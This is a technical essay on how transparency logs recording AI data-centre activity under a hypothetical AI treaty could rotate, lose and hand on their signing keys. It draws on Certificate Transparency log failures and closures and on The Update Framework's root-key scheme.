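# Rotation, compromise and succession of log signing keys over an AI treaty's lifetime

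## What log keys and witness keys do in a treaty record

A log signing key is the private key that the keeper of an append-only log uses to vouch for the log's contents. The keeper may add records, but nobody may change or remove them, and outsiders can detect any attempt to do so. Engineers built the first large logs of this kind in the 2010s to record website certificates. An international agreement restricting automated AI research (AI systems developing further AI systems) could use the same technique to record what data centres run. The log's signatures would then serve as evidence between states, and they would have to stay believable for as long as one party might accuse another over an old record. For an arms-control agreement that can mean decades, which is longer than anyone should use one key and longer than some of the organisations holding the keys will exist.

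Nobody has yet run a log like this for a treaty, so any claim about one is an inference from systems built for other purposes.

### One data centre and nine witnesses

Suppose the parties to such an agreement require every large data centre on their territory to record its activity in a log. A record might state that a job ran on 2,048 chips between two given times and include a hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint, commonly 32 bytes long, that anyone can compute from a piece of data. With a sound hash function, nobody can find two different pieces of data that share a fingerprint.

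A national agency is the custodian for one data centre, which means it runs the log and holds the log key. Nine witnesses, including agencies of other treaty parties and a few technical institutes, each hold their own key. The treaty's inspectorate is the verifier, which checks signatures and proofs before relying on a record.

The custodian summarises the whole log in a single root hash, using the calculation defined in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021). The custodian hashes each record, then hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. If the number of records is not a power of two, the list splits at the largest power of two below its length. With seven records, the first four combine into one hash, A. Records 5 and 6 combine into B, and record 7 has its own hash, C. If H is the hash function, the root is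 H(A, H(B, C)). A day earlier, when the log held six records, the root was H(A, B). A change to any record changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

The custodian signs checkpoints. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a specification from the community project C2SP, defines a checkpoint as the log's name, the number of records and the root hash, followed by the signature. The specification forbids a log from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. The witnesses exist because a dishonest custodian is technically able to break this rule.

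A consistency proof shows that a later checkpoint only added records to an earlier one. For the step from six records to seven, it consists of three hashes, A, B and C. A witness that holds the old checkpoint computes H(A, B) and compares it with the old root, then computes H(A, H(B, C)) and compares it with the new root. If both match, the first six records are the same in both versions. The witness can check this without seeing any records, which matters for data centres with commercial or military secrets. The proof grows slowly with the log. Laurie and colleagues give a maximum of log₂(n), rounded up, plus one hash for a log of n records, so a log of a million records needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. A similar list of hashes, called an inclusion proof, shows the inspectorate that a given record lies under a root, and for record 4 of the seven it also needs three hashes.

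C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out what a witness does when the custodian sends it a new checkpoint:

1. It checks the custodian's signature against the log keys that it accepts for this log, and ignores signatures from unknown keys.
2. It checks that the proof starts from the size of the last checkpoint that it cosigned for this log. If the sizes differ, it refuses and returns the size it has on file.
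3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log has not grown, it checks instead that the root hash is the same as before.
4. It stores the new checkpoint and only then returns its cosignature, a dated signature of its own.

A witness needs few resources because it keeps only the latest checkpoint of each log. However, it must compare each new checkpoint with the stored one and save the new one in a single indivisible step. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could leave it storing a checkpoint for a smaller version of the log that lacks the newest records.

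*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, also from C2SP, defines a cosignature as a statement that, on the given date, the given root hash was that of the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen. The witness makes no claim about what the custodian showed to others. A custodian could create a split view by keeping two versions of the log, one with an embarrassing job in it and one without, and showing each to different parties. A participant on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, wrote in 2022 that a reader can conclude from a cosignature only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness, and that it takes several independent witnesses to convince a user that everyone sees the same log.

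The inspectorate therefore requires a quorum, and in this example it accepts a checkpoint only if six of the nine witnesses have cosigned it. If a custodian shows one version to four witnesses and another to the other five, the inspectorate accepts neither. Two conflicting checkpoints could both reach six cosignatures only if some witnesses signed both, which an honest witness never does.

The same discussion also covered a witness's history with a log, which matters more for a treaty than for a website. A witness that has never seen a log has nothing to compare it with, so its first cosignature is close to no evidence of good conduct. Two cosignatures from one witness are stronger evidence because, according to a reply on the Sigsum mailing list, they amount to a claim that every record under the smaller checkpoint is still present under the larger one. A long unbroken series from the same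 witnesses is therefore better evidence than the same number of cosignatures from newcomers, and some of that history is lost each time a witness is replaced.

### What a thief with the log key can forge

Hashes and signatures do different work, and the difference decides how much damage a stolen key can do.

Hashes protect the content. If the inspectorate has a root hash on file from 2030, anyone can hand it the underlying records in 2055, and it can recompute the root. A match shows that these are the records of 2030, whoever supplied them. The check uses no key, so it works whatever has happened to the keys since. It depends on the hash function staying sound and on the inspectorate having kept the 32-byte root hash safe.

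A root hash needs a signature to show whose it is, because anyone can make up a list of records and compute a root for it. The custodian's signature ties the root to this log, and the cosignatures show that particular outsiders saw it by particular dates.

Suppose a thief copies the log key when the log holds seven records, and wants to replace record 3, which describes a forbidden job, with a harmless one. The replacement changes the hash A to A′, so the thief signs a checkpoint with the root H(A′, H(B, C)). The inspectorate still holds the six-record checkpoint with the root H(A, B), and it asks for a consistency proof. A proof that uses A′ fails to give the old root, and one that uses A fails to give the new root. The stolen key does not help the thief, because even the custodian could not produce a valid proof.

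A state that joined the agreement last week is in a weaker position because it has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the forged one, and the forgery's signature is valid. Without witnesses, it cannot tell the false log from the true one. With witnesses, the thief also needs six cosignatures, and every witness with a checkpoint on file will ask for the same proof, which he cannot produce. He would have to steal or buy six witness keys as well. The witnesses' dates also help, because a date signed only with the log key is worth little after a theft, when the thief can write any date he likes.

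Witnesses do not stop false additions. A thief, or a dishonest custodian, can append an invented record after the genuine ones. The consistency proof will verify, because nothing earlier has changed, and the witnesses will cosign. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates the checks that a log's operator is behaving correctly from the check that the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people easily forget some of the checks and believe a log is verified when it is not. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a treaty record that anyone has built, an experimental system that seals records of AI agents' runs with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an append-only log. In the paper's tests, verification rejected all three classes of tampering tried, but the paper concedes the same limit: whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and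 no later check will detect it.

A log can show that nobody later rewrote the custodian's account, but not that the account was true. Evidence of that has to come from inspections, re-runs of declared jobs or informants.

### Certificate Transparency as a source of evidence

Most knowledge of how log keys age comes from Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate authority is an organisation that attests that a public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers rely on these attestations when they open encrypted connections. In 2011 intruders compromised the authority DigiNotar and used it to issue false certificates, and engineers at Google began to design logs that would expose such certificates. Today an authority sends each new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT, which is a signed promise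 to include the certificate within a fixed period. The authority usually attaches the SCTs to the certificate. The browser, acting as verifier, checks the SCTs against its maker's list of approved logs, and Chrome has required them for all newly issued certificates since 2018. A log key therefore signs both SCTs and checkpoints, which the standard calls signed tree heads. In version 2.0 of the standard, Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can show different versions of itself to different clients. They conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave remedies outside the standard. Hardly any operators have adopted version 2.0, and they have built instead on the first version, from 2013, but both versions use the same hash tree.

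A certificate log differs from a treaty log mainly in how long its entries matter. A certificate expires within months or at most a few years, and after that no browser needs its SCTs. The standard's procedure for closing a log depends on this. The operator announces the closure, stops accepting certificates, publishes a final checkpoint and may then destroy the private key. The operator should keep the log readable until the certificates in it have expired or exist in other logs, and has no further duties after that.

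A treaty record has no such date. An accusation about a job that ran in 2031 may surface in 2055, when the custodian's key has changed several times and some of the nine witnesses have closed. Certificate Transparency is therefore good evidence on how operators replace keys, lose them and shut logs down over a few years, but much weaker evidence on whether anyone still trusts a signature after thirty years. Certificate logs are also public, and website owners have a reason to check them for false entries under their own names. A log of AI activity would probably be confidential, so fewer people could notice a bad record.

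### AI agreements and log keys in late 2026

No binding agreement of the kind assumed here appears to exist as of late November 2026. The Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, has the best claim to be the first binding AI treaty. The Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (Portfolio, 2026) reported in September that the convention had still not entered into force, because it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, and only the European Union had deposited one. In any case, the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a ban or cap on automated research lies outside its purpose.

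The United States and China have come closer to the subject but further from anything binding. In September 2026 they agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither includes enforcement or verification, and classes both as confidence-building measures, well short of arms control. After another meeting in November, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), nobody had given details of their content or timing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US,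 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. A log can't be used to verify compliance until there is a written rule.

Researchers have gone further than governments. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of verification, from security features on chips to whistleblower programmes. In the on-chip layer, AI chips would log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis, though the paper describes technical problems that are still unsolved and severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe data centres that keep a registry of what their chips do. Verifiers would check the registry, partly by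 re-running declared jobs, and then check that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few to hide a violation.

Scher and Thiergart treat key theft as a central danger, but the key they discuss belongs to a chip. A chip could prove its location by signing messages to servers around the world, and anyone who extracted its private key could fake that location. They assume the attackers are well-resourced states, which is the right assumption for log keys too. Neither report's summary or table of contents covers the long-term custody of log keys or their transfer to a successor. The nearest heading is for an appendix by Baker and colleagues on storing sensitive data for verification. Both proposals need records that stay credible. A registry can get by with one key and one custodian if a verifier checks it next month, but it can't count on either lasting if it has to settle a dispute a generation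 later.

### Four events in the life of a key

Over such a period the custodian will replace its log key on planned dates, and verifiers will need reason to believe that the old and new keys belong to the same log. Someone may also steal the key and forge signatures that look exactly like genuine ones. The signature algorithm may have to change, most likely because a large quantum computer could forge signatures made with today's common methods. Finally, the custodian may leave because a state withdraws from the agreement, a government abolishes the agency, or a company goes bankrupt. Somebody else must then keep the log available and perhaps continue it. All four events can also affect witness keys, but the inspectorate can lose three of the nine witnesses and still reach its quorum of six.

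## Closing a log and opening a new one with a new key

The simplest way to renew a log's key is to replace the whole log. The custodian closes the old log for good, destroys its key and opens a new log with a new key. Certificate Transparency works this way and offers more than a decade of experience, including several closures that went badly.

### Why a log might keep one key for life

In the first version of Certificate Transparency, a log's identifier was the hash of its public key, so a log with a different key was a different log. In version 2.0, Laurie and colleagues replaced the hash with a registered number independent of the key. They could then have allowed a log to change its key, but they kept the key among the parameters that an operator fixes before the log opens and never changes. They also barred any two logs from sharing a key pair.

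Sigsum ties a log's name more tightly to its key. By default, the name is a fixed prefix followed by the hash of the log's public key. An early specification also had logs and witnesses include that hash in the data they sign, so that nobody could pass off a signature for one log as a signature for another.

Names of this kind make a witness much easier to run. Suppose a witness's operator is asked to add a log called "Data centre 14". If anyone can choose any name, she has to find out who is entitled to this one, and a developer on Sigsum's mailing list has described what can happen if she gets it wrong. An attacker creates a key, presents it under somebody else's log name and has the witness cosign a checkpoint full of invented records. When the real log sends its next checkpoint, no consistency proof can connect it to the one the witness has already stored, so the witness refuses to cosign.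 The attacker has then cut the real log off from one of its witnesses without stealing anything. To prevent this, somebody has to certify which key belongs to which name, and the owners of the names will then want a public log of those certificates.

If the name comes from the key, the attack fails, because the attacker's key gives his log a different name. The developer estimates that the only permanent effect of adding a bad log is the loss of about 100 bytes of the witness's storage. A witness could even run on a small hardware token that accepts any log presented to it. This would help a treaty whose witnesses belong to rival governments, because the witnesses could all start cosigning a log before the governments had agreed which ministry speaks for the data centre. The inspectorate would still have to know whose log it was, and the developer concedes that deciding which logs to trust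 always takes more information than a key.

A single key also makes old signatures easier to judge. A verifier in 2055 needs only one public key to check any checkpoint from the log, and unless someone stole the private key, only one party can have signed it. If the log had used six keys, the verifier would also have to establish which one was in force when the checkpoint was signed. Once the custodian has destroyed the private key, nobody can steal it, although outsiders cannot confirm that no copy survives.

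### The standard procedure for closing a log

Laurie and colleagues recommend that the operator first announce the closure to verifiers and monitors (the programs that watch logs for suspicious certificates). Their protocol has no message for this, so the operator has to use other channels. Once the log has stopped accepting certificates, it answers new submissions with the error code "shutdown". The operator should then wait until no certificate is pending and the maximum merge delay, the longest a log may take to add a certificate, has passed since the last accepted submission. After that, it signs the final checkpoint and publishes it as one of the log's parameters.

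The final checkpoint lets outsiders check that the log has closed. A verifier that has this checkpoint can reject any larger one, even if it carries a valid signature from the log's key. The procedure as a whole protects websites, because if browsers simply stopped recognising a log, its SCTs would become invalid while some certificates carrying them were still in use.

The rule on algorithms is stricter. A log can't change its signature algorithm, because browsers must still be able to check the SCTs it has already issued. The operator could add algorithms but not remove any. A log that adopted a new hash algorithm would also have to keep supporting the old one for verifiers that had not been updated. Laurie and colleagues decided that supporting several algorithms in one log would complicate verifiers' software too much. If an algorithm in a live log has to be retired, the operator must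 therefore freeze the log and should start another. Owners of certificates that still need SCTs should submit those certificates to the new log. Under the same rule, every treaty log would have to close on the day its signature algorithm became unsafe.

The working group behind the standard had been discussing closures since at least 2015, when *log shutdown timeline and behavior* (Kent, 2015) endorsed a list of open questions about how long a closed log should stay readable, how far ahead and through what channel the operator should announce the closure, and how the log should refuse new submissions. The finished standard ties the readable period to expiry dates and provides an error code for refused submissions. It sets no notice period and no channel for the announcement, and both omissions later caused trouble.

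### Logs that accept records for a fixed period

In July 2021, a few months before the standard appeared, Rich Salz argued in the working group that a log's key is a long-term key for signing data, and that none of the logs then in use had needed to change its key or algorithm. Sleevi (2021), in *Martin Duke's No Objection on draft-ietf-trans-rfc6962-bis-39*, replied that logs were already renewing their identities once a year and would probably do so more often in future. Both can be right, because operators didn't change the key of an existing log but kept opening new logs, each with a new key.

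Certificate Transparency log operators closed logs and opened new ones because browser makers required each log to cover a limited period. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log* defines the acceptance window as the range of expiry dates a certificate must fall within for the log to accept it. A certificate issued in October 2025 that expires in March 2026 belongs in a log for the first half of 2026, so an operator has several logs open at once. When the window has passed, every certificate in the log has expired and the operator can retire the log. Sleevi describes this as a way of pruning storage.

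Operators wanted to prune logs because of their size. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, describes the problem at Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs. It had cut the period covered by each log in its Oak family from a year to six months, but each log still took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and the annual cloud bill was approaching seven figures. Let's Encrypt therefore decided to close Oak and move to a cheaper design. It planned to freeze Oak on 30 November 2025 and shut it down on 28 February 2026, having revised these dates so that browsers would fully trust the new logs before the old ones stopped taking certificates. It later confirmed the freeze in a forum post that pointed users to the new Sycamore and Willow logs.

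Treaty records don't expire, so a treaty would have to assign them to logs by the date of the activity or of the submission. Logs outside Certificate Transparency can have fixed periods too. In 2021 Sigsum ran a public prototype log with its own key and a fixed period of about six weeks, from late October to early December. But if a treaty opened a new log every year, after thirty years somebody would have to keep thirty logs, and verifiers would have to recognise them as one history.

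### Joining each log to the next

The closing steps in the standard do not link a log to its replacement. The developer on Sigsum's mailing list proposed a way to do this. The new log starts under a new key, and its first record contains the old log's last signed checkpoint. The old log's closing notice can also point to the new log.

Two links connect the old log and the new one. The backward link is the old log's last checkpoint, copied into the new log's first record. It identifies the log being continued and fixes its contents, but it doesn't show that the new log is authorized, because an impostor can copy a published checkpoint too. The forward link is a notice that names the successor and is signed with the old key. It shows that the new log is authorized, because only the holder of the old key can sign it, but it doesn't by itself fix the old log's contents.

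It may seem that neither log can be finished first, since each has to mention the other. Names derived from keys solve this. The custodian can generate the new key in advance, and the new log then has a name before it has any records. For a national agency that closes its 2031 log, the following order would work:

1. In December, the agency generates the key for 2032 and computes the new log's name from it.
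2. It stops accepting records for the 2031 log, adds everything still pending, and appends a closing notice with the name of the 2032 log as the last record.
3. It signs the final checkpoint, which covers the notice, and collects the witnesses' cosignatures.
4. It opens the 2032 log. The first record contains the final checkpoint of 2031 with its signature and cosignatures.
5. The inspectorate checks both links, and only then does the agency destroy the 2031 key.

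Putting the notice inside the log stops the agency from quietly naming two successors. To name two, it would have to show different parties different versions of the last record, and the quorum of witnesses is there to prevent such a split view. A notice on a website wouldn't have this protection.

### Thirty yearly logs

Suppose the treaty runs from 2031 to 2060, the agency opens one log a year for its data centre, and each log holds a million records. The agency will use 30 keys and join one log to the next 29 times.

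A state that joins the treaty in 2055 may want to check a record from June 2031 while trusting only the current checkpoint. It first needs an inclusion proof that the record lies under the final root of the 2031 log. It then needs a proof that this final checkpoint is the first record of the 2032 log, another that the final checkpoint of 2032 is the first record of the 2033 log, and so on up to the 2055 log. Each of these 25 inclusion proofs contains at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes, so together they take up at most 16,000 bytes, plus the 24 linking records. An ordinary laptop could check the whole chain in well under a second. An inspectorate that has kept every final checkpoint needs only the first proof.

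The chain consists of hashes, so leaking an old key doesn't break it. Someone who stole a surviving copy of the 2031 key in 2050 could sign a false final checkpoint for the 2031 log, but the 2032 log would already contain the true one, and every later log would depend on it.

Thirty logs per data centre would also take up little of each witness's storage. 100 data centres would use 3,000 logs over the treaty's lifetime, and a witness storing 100 bytes for each log would need 300 kilobytes.

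The joins between logs are a bigger problem for witnesses, because a witness compares checkpoints only within a single log. It treats the 2032 log as new, so its checks would not reveal that the first record contains the wrong checkpoint for 2031, or no checkpoint. Each January, the agency could in principle start from a doctored history and still collect valid cosignatures. The inspectorate would notice if it looked. A treaty could also require every witness to inspect a new log's first record, with an inclusion proof, and compare it with the final checkpoint the witness holds for the old log. This would be a small addition to the software, but it would remove part of the advantage of key-derived names, because witnesses would again have to know which log continues which.

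### Records that fall between two logs

A record is most likely to go missing when one year's log closes and the next opens. Suppose a job finishes at 23:50 on 31 December 2031. The data centre submits the record, and the agency returns a signed receipt promising to add it within 24 hours. If the agency signs the final checkpoint at midnight without adding the record, the 2031 log can never include it, and the 2032 log may refuse it because it carries a 2031 date. The data centre then has a valid receipt for a record that is in neither log. A dishonest agency could do this deliberately and blame a clerical error.

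The waiting period in the standard closes this gap if the agency observes it. Jobs that run across the new year need their own rule. If the agency sorts records by start date, the record of a job that runs from 30 December to 3 January belongs in a log that may close before the record exists. It is probably safest to put every record in whichever log is open when the agency accepts it. If the data centre also numbers its records and continues the count across the new year, inspectors can spot a missing one from the numbers alone.

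DigiCert, another certificate authority that runs logs, made roughly this mistake with its CT1 log, which it shut down on 4 January 2022. Six days later O'Brien (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, announced that from 24 January Chrome would no longer treat the log as current. Andrew Ayer, who runs a log monitoring service, replied that CT1 had come back online for about two hours on 11 January and published a new checkpoint. The log had grown from 24,897,274 entries to 24,899,054, and all 1,780 new entries had timestamps from 4 January. For a week, SCTs that browsers would count had been in circulation while monitors could not see the entries they covered.

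Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert said that staff had restarted the log to answer a couple of inquiries, and the log had then added the submissions still in its queue. He did not think there was a standard practice for retiring a log. The new standard, with its rule on pending submissions, had come out only the month before, and operators were still running logs on the first version. DigiCert put the log back online for several days so that monitors could catch up. Google's mirror of the log still missed the extra entries, and Ayer eventually attached them to a message on the mailing list.

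Nobody in the discussion accused DigiCert of bad faith, but a treaty custodian acting in bad faith could reopen a closed log in the same way and append records with old dates. Witnesses that followed the protocol would cosign the result, because the larger checkpoint extends the smaller one. The treaty would need an extra rule forbidding witnesses to cosign any checkpoint after a log's final one. Witnesses don't see the records, including the closing notice, so the custodian would have to mark the checkpoint itself as final. The mark could go after the root hash, where the checkpoint layout documented on pkg.go.dev allows additional data.

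Ayer also described how an attacker could exploit an announced shutdown by submitting a fraudulent certificate just before the announced time, collecting the SCT, and relying on the log to go offline before any monitor has seen the entry. A treaty log that closes every 31 December would offer a similar opportunity once a year, unless the custodian had to keep it readable well past the final checkpoint.

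Newer certificate logs remove the underlying weakness by adding each submission to the tree before they return the SCT, so the SCT is no longer a promise to add it later. Aas explains that this makes the wait slightly longer. Ayer recommends the same method in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*. He counted 23 failures of certificate logs between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. In six of the fatal cases, the log had issued an SCT for a certificate but never added the certificate to the tree. A treaty log could adopt the newer method with almost no disadvantage, because nobody needs a receipt for a finished job within seconds, as a website owner may need a certificate.

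### Logs that close although their key is sound

Of the 16 fatal failures Ayer counts, only the 2020 failure of DigiCert's CT2 log came from a stolen key. Better key security would not have prevented the others, and the clearest example is DigiCert's Yeti2022 log.

On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitoring service downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root hash that differed from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traces the error to entry 65,562,066. He computed the correct hash of that entry and flipped the hash's bits one at a time until the result appeared in the tree. Only the lowest bit of the first byte was wrong. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed it before DigiCert signed the root.

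DigiCert couldn't repair the log. Making the entry fit the tree would have required a certificate whose hash matched the damaged value, and nobody can find one if the hash function is sound. DigiCert couldn't correct the tree either, because it had already signed a checkpoint with the wrong root, and signing a different root for the same tree size would look exactly like fraud. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that the operator was to blame, but Chrome retired the log three weeks later. In May 2023, another flipped bit ended another DigiCert log, Nessie2024.

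This weakens the case for giving one log a series of keys so that it never has to close, because a new key doesn't repair a damaged tree. Even a treaty that preferred to change keys within a log would need a procedure for closing a log and joining it to a successor, and might have to use that procedure at a few days' notice.

Such closures hardly affect websites, Ayer explains, because each certificate carries SCTs from several logs, and browsers accept it as long as at least one of those logs is still approved. A data centre with a single log has no backup. If a flipped bit damaged the record of a disputed job, the agency would have to enter the record again in the successor log and explain why the inclusion proof in the old one fails, and other parties might well not believe the explanation. The treaty could avoid much of this by requiring the data centre to send every record to two logs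 on separate machines, preferably with different software.

Replacement logs can also fail. DigiCert's second log for the same period, Yeti 2022-2, suffered an unrecoverable database failure. DeBlasio announced the log's retirement in September 2022 in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (2022). IPng Networks replaced a log more smoothly in 2025. According to its *Certificate Transparency* (2025), a software bug put wrong data into two entries of its log for the second half of 2026. IPng retired the log on 8 September 2025, long before that period began, and replaced it with another of almost the same name.

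Replacing logs frequently also adds risk, because somebody has to configure each new one. According to Ayer, a log failed in 2016 because its operator had used the same key for a test log, and two more failed in 2020 because an operator had connected a test log to the live storage. A custodian who opens a new log every year for thirty years could make such mistakes each time. Log software can catch some of them. Ayer recommends a lock in Sunlight, a program for running certificate logs. The lock detects reused keys and stops two machines from writing to the same log.

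### Keeping closed logs available

A closed log is useful only while people can still read it. In Certificate Transparency, the arguments over log closures since 2025 have mostly been about whether closed logs remain readable.

Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, announced the closure of a log whose period had ended. He and his colleague froze it on 13 January 2026, published the final checkpoint, made an archive and took the log offline on 19 January. Within about a quarter of an hour, Ayer objected that Chrome still listed the log as usable. Valsorda asked why it mattered for security whether a log was frozen or offline, since in both cases the operator asserts that nothing will follow the final checkpoint. Ayer answered that a new monitor could no longer confirm the log's contents for itself without fetching the archive. He accepted that no unexpired certificate was at risk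 in this case, but said that monitors would raise alarms about the missing log and that people who see many false alarms stop paying attention.

Valsorda restored read access the same day but refused to let the log accept new entries again, because an untested reversal seemed riskier than the problem it would solve. Joe DeBlasio of Chrome's Certificate Transparency team explained that operators were not allowed to turn off a log that Chrome still listed as usable, and apologised for not telling them sooner. Chrome updated logs' statuses by hand and in batches, often several weeks after a log's period had ended. IPng paused the closures it had under way and proposed a timetable under which an operator would remove read access only after Chrome had changed the log's status.

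A state that joins the treaty in 2055 is in the same position as Ayer's new monitor. It may distrust all the existing monitors and want to read the records itself, even though Valsorda was right that those monitors could vouch collectively for what they had seen. The custodian should therefore need the inspectorate to confirm the date before it takes a closed log offline.

Valsorda had meant to store the Tuscolo data with the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, but the log exceeded its limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item. He instead offered the data as a torrent, a download that works only while somebody keeps sharing the file, and asked for suggestions on where to keep it long term. Size should be less of a problem for a treaty. If one data centre produced a million records of 1,000 bytes each per year, thirty years of its records would total 30 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick.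 Confidentiality would be a harder problem, because most states would refuse to deposit such records in a public library.

Valsorda (2025) started what became the ct-archive project in *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs*. Google was then running mirrors of many old logs, which he did not think was sustainable forever. His tools pack a log into compressed files of about 16.8 million entries each. Every file also contains the log's signed checkpoint and the hashes needed to check the file's entries against that checkpoint, so a reader can verify one file without the others. The first sample, a DigiCert log from 2018, has 90,785,920 entries in six files. Valsorda hoped that operators would archive their own logs.

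DigiCert didn't do so at its next large closure. Roos (2026), in *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs*, announced on 26 May 2026 that the company would switch off a group of frozen logs on 4 June, nine days later. Valsorda's project had already captured most of them, but not those for the second half of 2025, and he asked DigiCert to archive these itself. A week later he pointed out that he couldn't download them from outside in time, because each log would take about four million requests, or a month and a half at the one request per second he assumed DigiCert would allow. The day before the shutdown, DigiCert postponed it for these logs and raised the limit. Valsorda finished downloading them by 8 June, and DigiCert promised to give more notice in future.

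The complete record of those two logs survived because a volunteer asked for it and the operator was willing to wait. A treaty can't depend on either, so it would be safer for the inspectorate and several parties to copy each log while it is still running, in encrypted form if necessary. They would then have little left to copy when the log closed.

Even a complete copy can be hard to use. In January 2026, umar (*Parsing & Accessing Shutdown Shards from Internet Archieve*, 2026) asked for help with the archive of a DigiCert log from 2025, after unpacking a file and finding no clear way to extract the entries. The solution was a function in Valsorda's Sunlight software. That archive was at most a few months old. An inspector who opens the 2031 log in 2055 will need a full description of the file format, and preferably a working program to read it, stored with the records.

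## Keeping one log and having each key name its successor

A treaty could avoid the yearly joins by keeping one log for its whole lifetime and changing only the key that signs the checkpoints. The log would then need a name that stays the same when the key changes, and verifiers would need a way to tell the custodian's new key from an impostor's.

### One hash tree for the whole treaty

If the same data centre put its million records a year from 2031 to 2060 in a single log, the log would hold 30 million records at the end. A consistency proof between any two of its checkpoints would need at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. A state that joins in 2055 could check a record from June 2031 with one inclusion proof of at most 25 hashes, instead of a chain of proofs through the yearly logs.

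Continuity matters far more than the saving. A witness that started in 2031 can compare every checkpoint with the one before it for thirty years. If the agency started a new log each year, the first checkpoint in each log would have no earlier one to be compared with.

Keeping one log also means that no record can go missing between one year's log and the next. A damaged tree could still force the log to close early, so the treaty would keep in reserve the procedure for joining it to a successor log.

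*Transparency Log Checkpoints* already provides for a lasting name. The first line of every checkpoint, called the origin, identifies the log. The specification recommends an origin that looks like a web address, such as example.com/log42, but software should not assume that anything exists at that address. A log could therefore keep its name after the website, or the agency that ran it, had gone. However, such an origin doesn't show which key may sign for the log, so the treaty loses the protection of key-derived names and has to establish the valid key in some other way.

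### Signing with the old and new keys at once

Suppose the agency has used key K1 since 2031 and wants to switch to K2 in January 2036. The simplest method is an overlap, in which the agency signs every checkpoint with both keys from July to December 2035. *Transparency Log Checkpoints* requires software to ignore signatures from keys it doesn't know, and mentions key rotation as one use of this rule. An inspectorate that knows only K1 checks that signature and ignores the other. A ministry that has already installed K2 can check either. Verifiers can install K2 on different days, but all of them should have it by the time the agency stops using K1.

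Both signatures cover the same tree size and root hash, so the overlap doesn't create two versions of the log. The ban on signing inconsistent checkpoints applies to the log, not to a particular key, so changing keys doesn't release the agency from anything it signed with K1.

But it would have to test the parties' software beforehand. Another published description of the checkpoint format allows only one signature from the log itself on each checkpoint, and a program written to that description might reject a checkpoint with two.

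The overlap solves the timing problem but doesn't establish who is entitled to sign. Anyone can add a signature from their own key to a published checkpoint, and verifiers will ignore it, just as they ignore K2's signature until they know about K2. Someone has to tell them that K2 belongs to the agency. The witnesses need to know about K2 too, or they will refuse to cosign once K1 is no longer used. A diplomatic note might be enough if there are only a few verifiers, but engineers who had to reach millions of computers needed an announcement that software could check, and they have found several ways to make one.

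### Root files that old and new keys both sign

The Update Framework is a specification for protecting software updates, based on work that began in late 2009. It separates the keys that computers use every day from a small set of root keys, which people should keep offline. The root keys sign a numbered root file, which lists the keys trusted for each task, including the root keys themselves, and states how many of them must sign.

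For a treaty log, five officials might each hold a root key, and any three signatures would be enough. The log key would sign checkpoints every hour, while the root keys stayed in five safes. To replace the log key, three officials would sign a new root file that listed its successor.

Replacing root keys takes more care, because the file that changes them also changes who may approve the next file. The Update Framework requires each new version of that file to have enough signatures to meet both the previous version's rules and its own. If version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three, then at least two of version 1's keys and three of version 2's keys must sign version 2. The old keys' signatures authorize the change, while the new keys' signatures prove that somebody holds the matching private keys and that a clerk hasn't listed the wrong keys.

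Suppose a state has paid no attention since version 3 and the log has reached version 6. Its software would catch up as follows:

1. It starts from its stored copy of version 3, even if that file has expired.
2. It downloads version 4 and checks the signatures against the keys and thresholds of both versions.
3. It confirms that the version number is exactly one higher, and stores version 4 as its new trusted file.
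4. It repeats this for versions 5 and 6, and stops when it finds no version 7.
5. It then checks that version 6 has not expired.

This works only if somebody keeps every version available. A log that changed its root keys every five years would have six small files after thirty years.

An attacker who controls the server needs no key to withhold the newest root file. Verifiers then keep trusting the keys in the old file, including any stolen log key that the new one was meant to remove. The Update Framework calls this a freeze attack and relies on expiry dates to limit it. A March 2026 draft change to *The Update Framework Specification* (Cappos, Kuppusamy and Lock, 2026) describes this limit as weak, because operators usually give root files very long lives to avoid using the root keys often. It recommends that operators also replace the short-lived key used to certify that the other files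 are current whenever they issue a new root file, so that clients that miss the new root file notice much sooner. Treaty parties have an easier defence, since they can exchange root files among themselves and see at once if one of them is behind.

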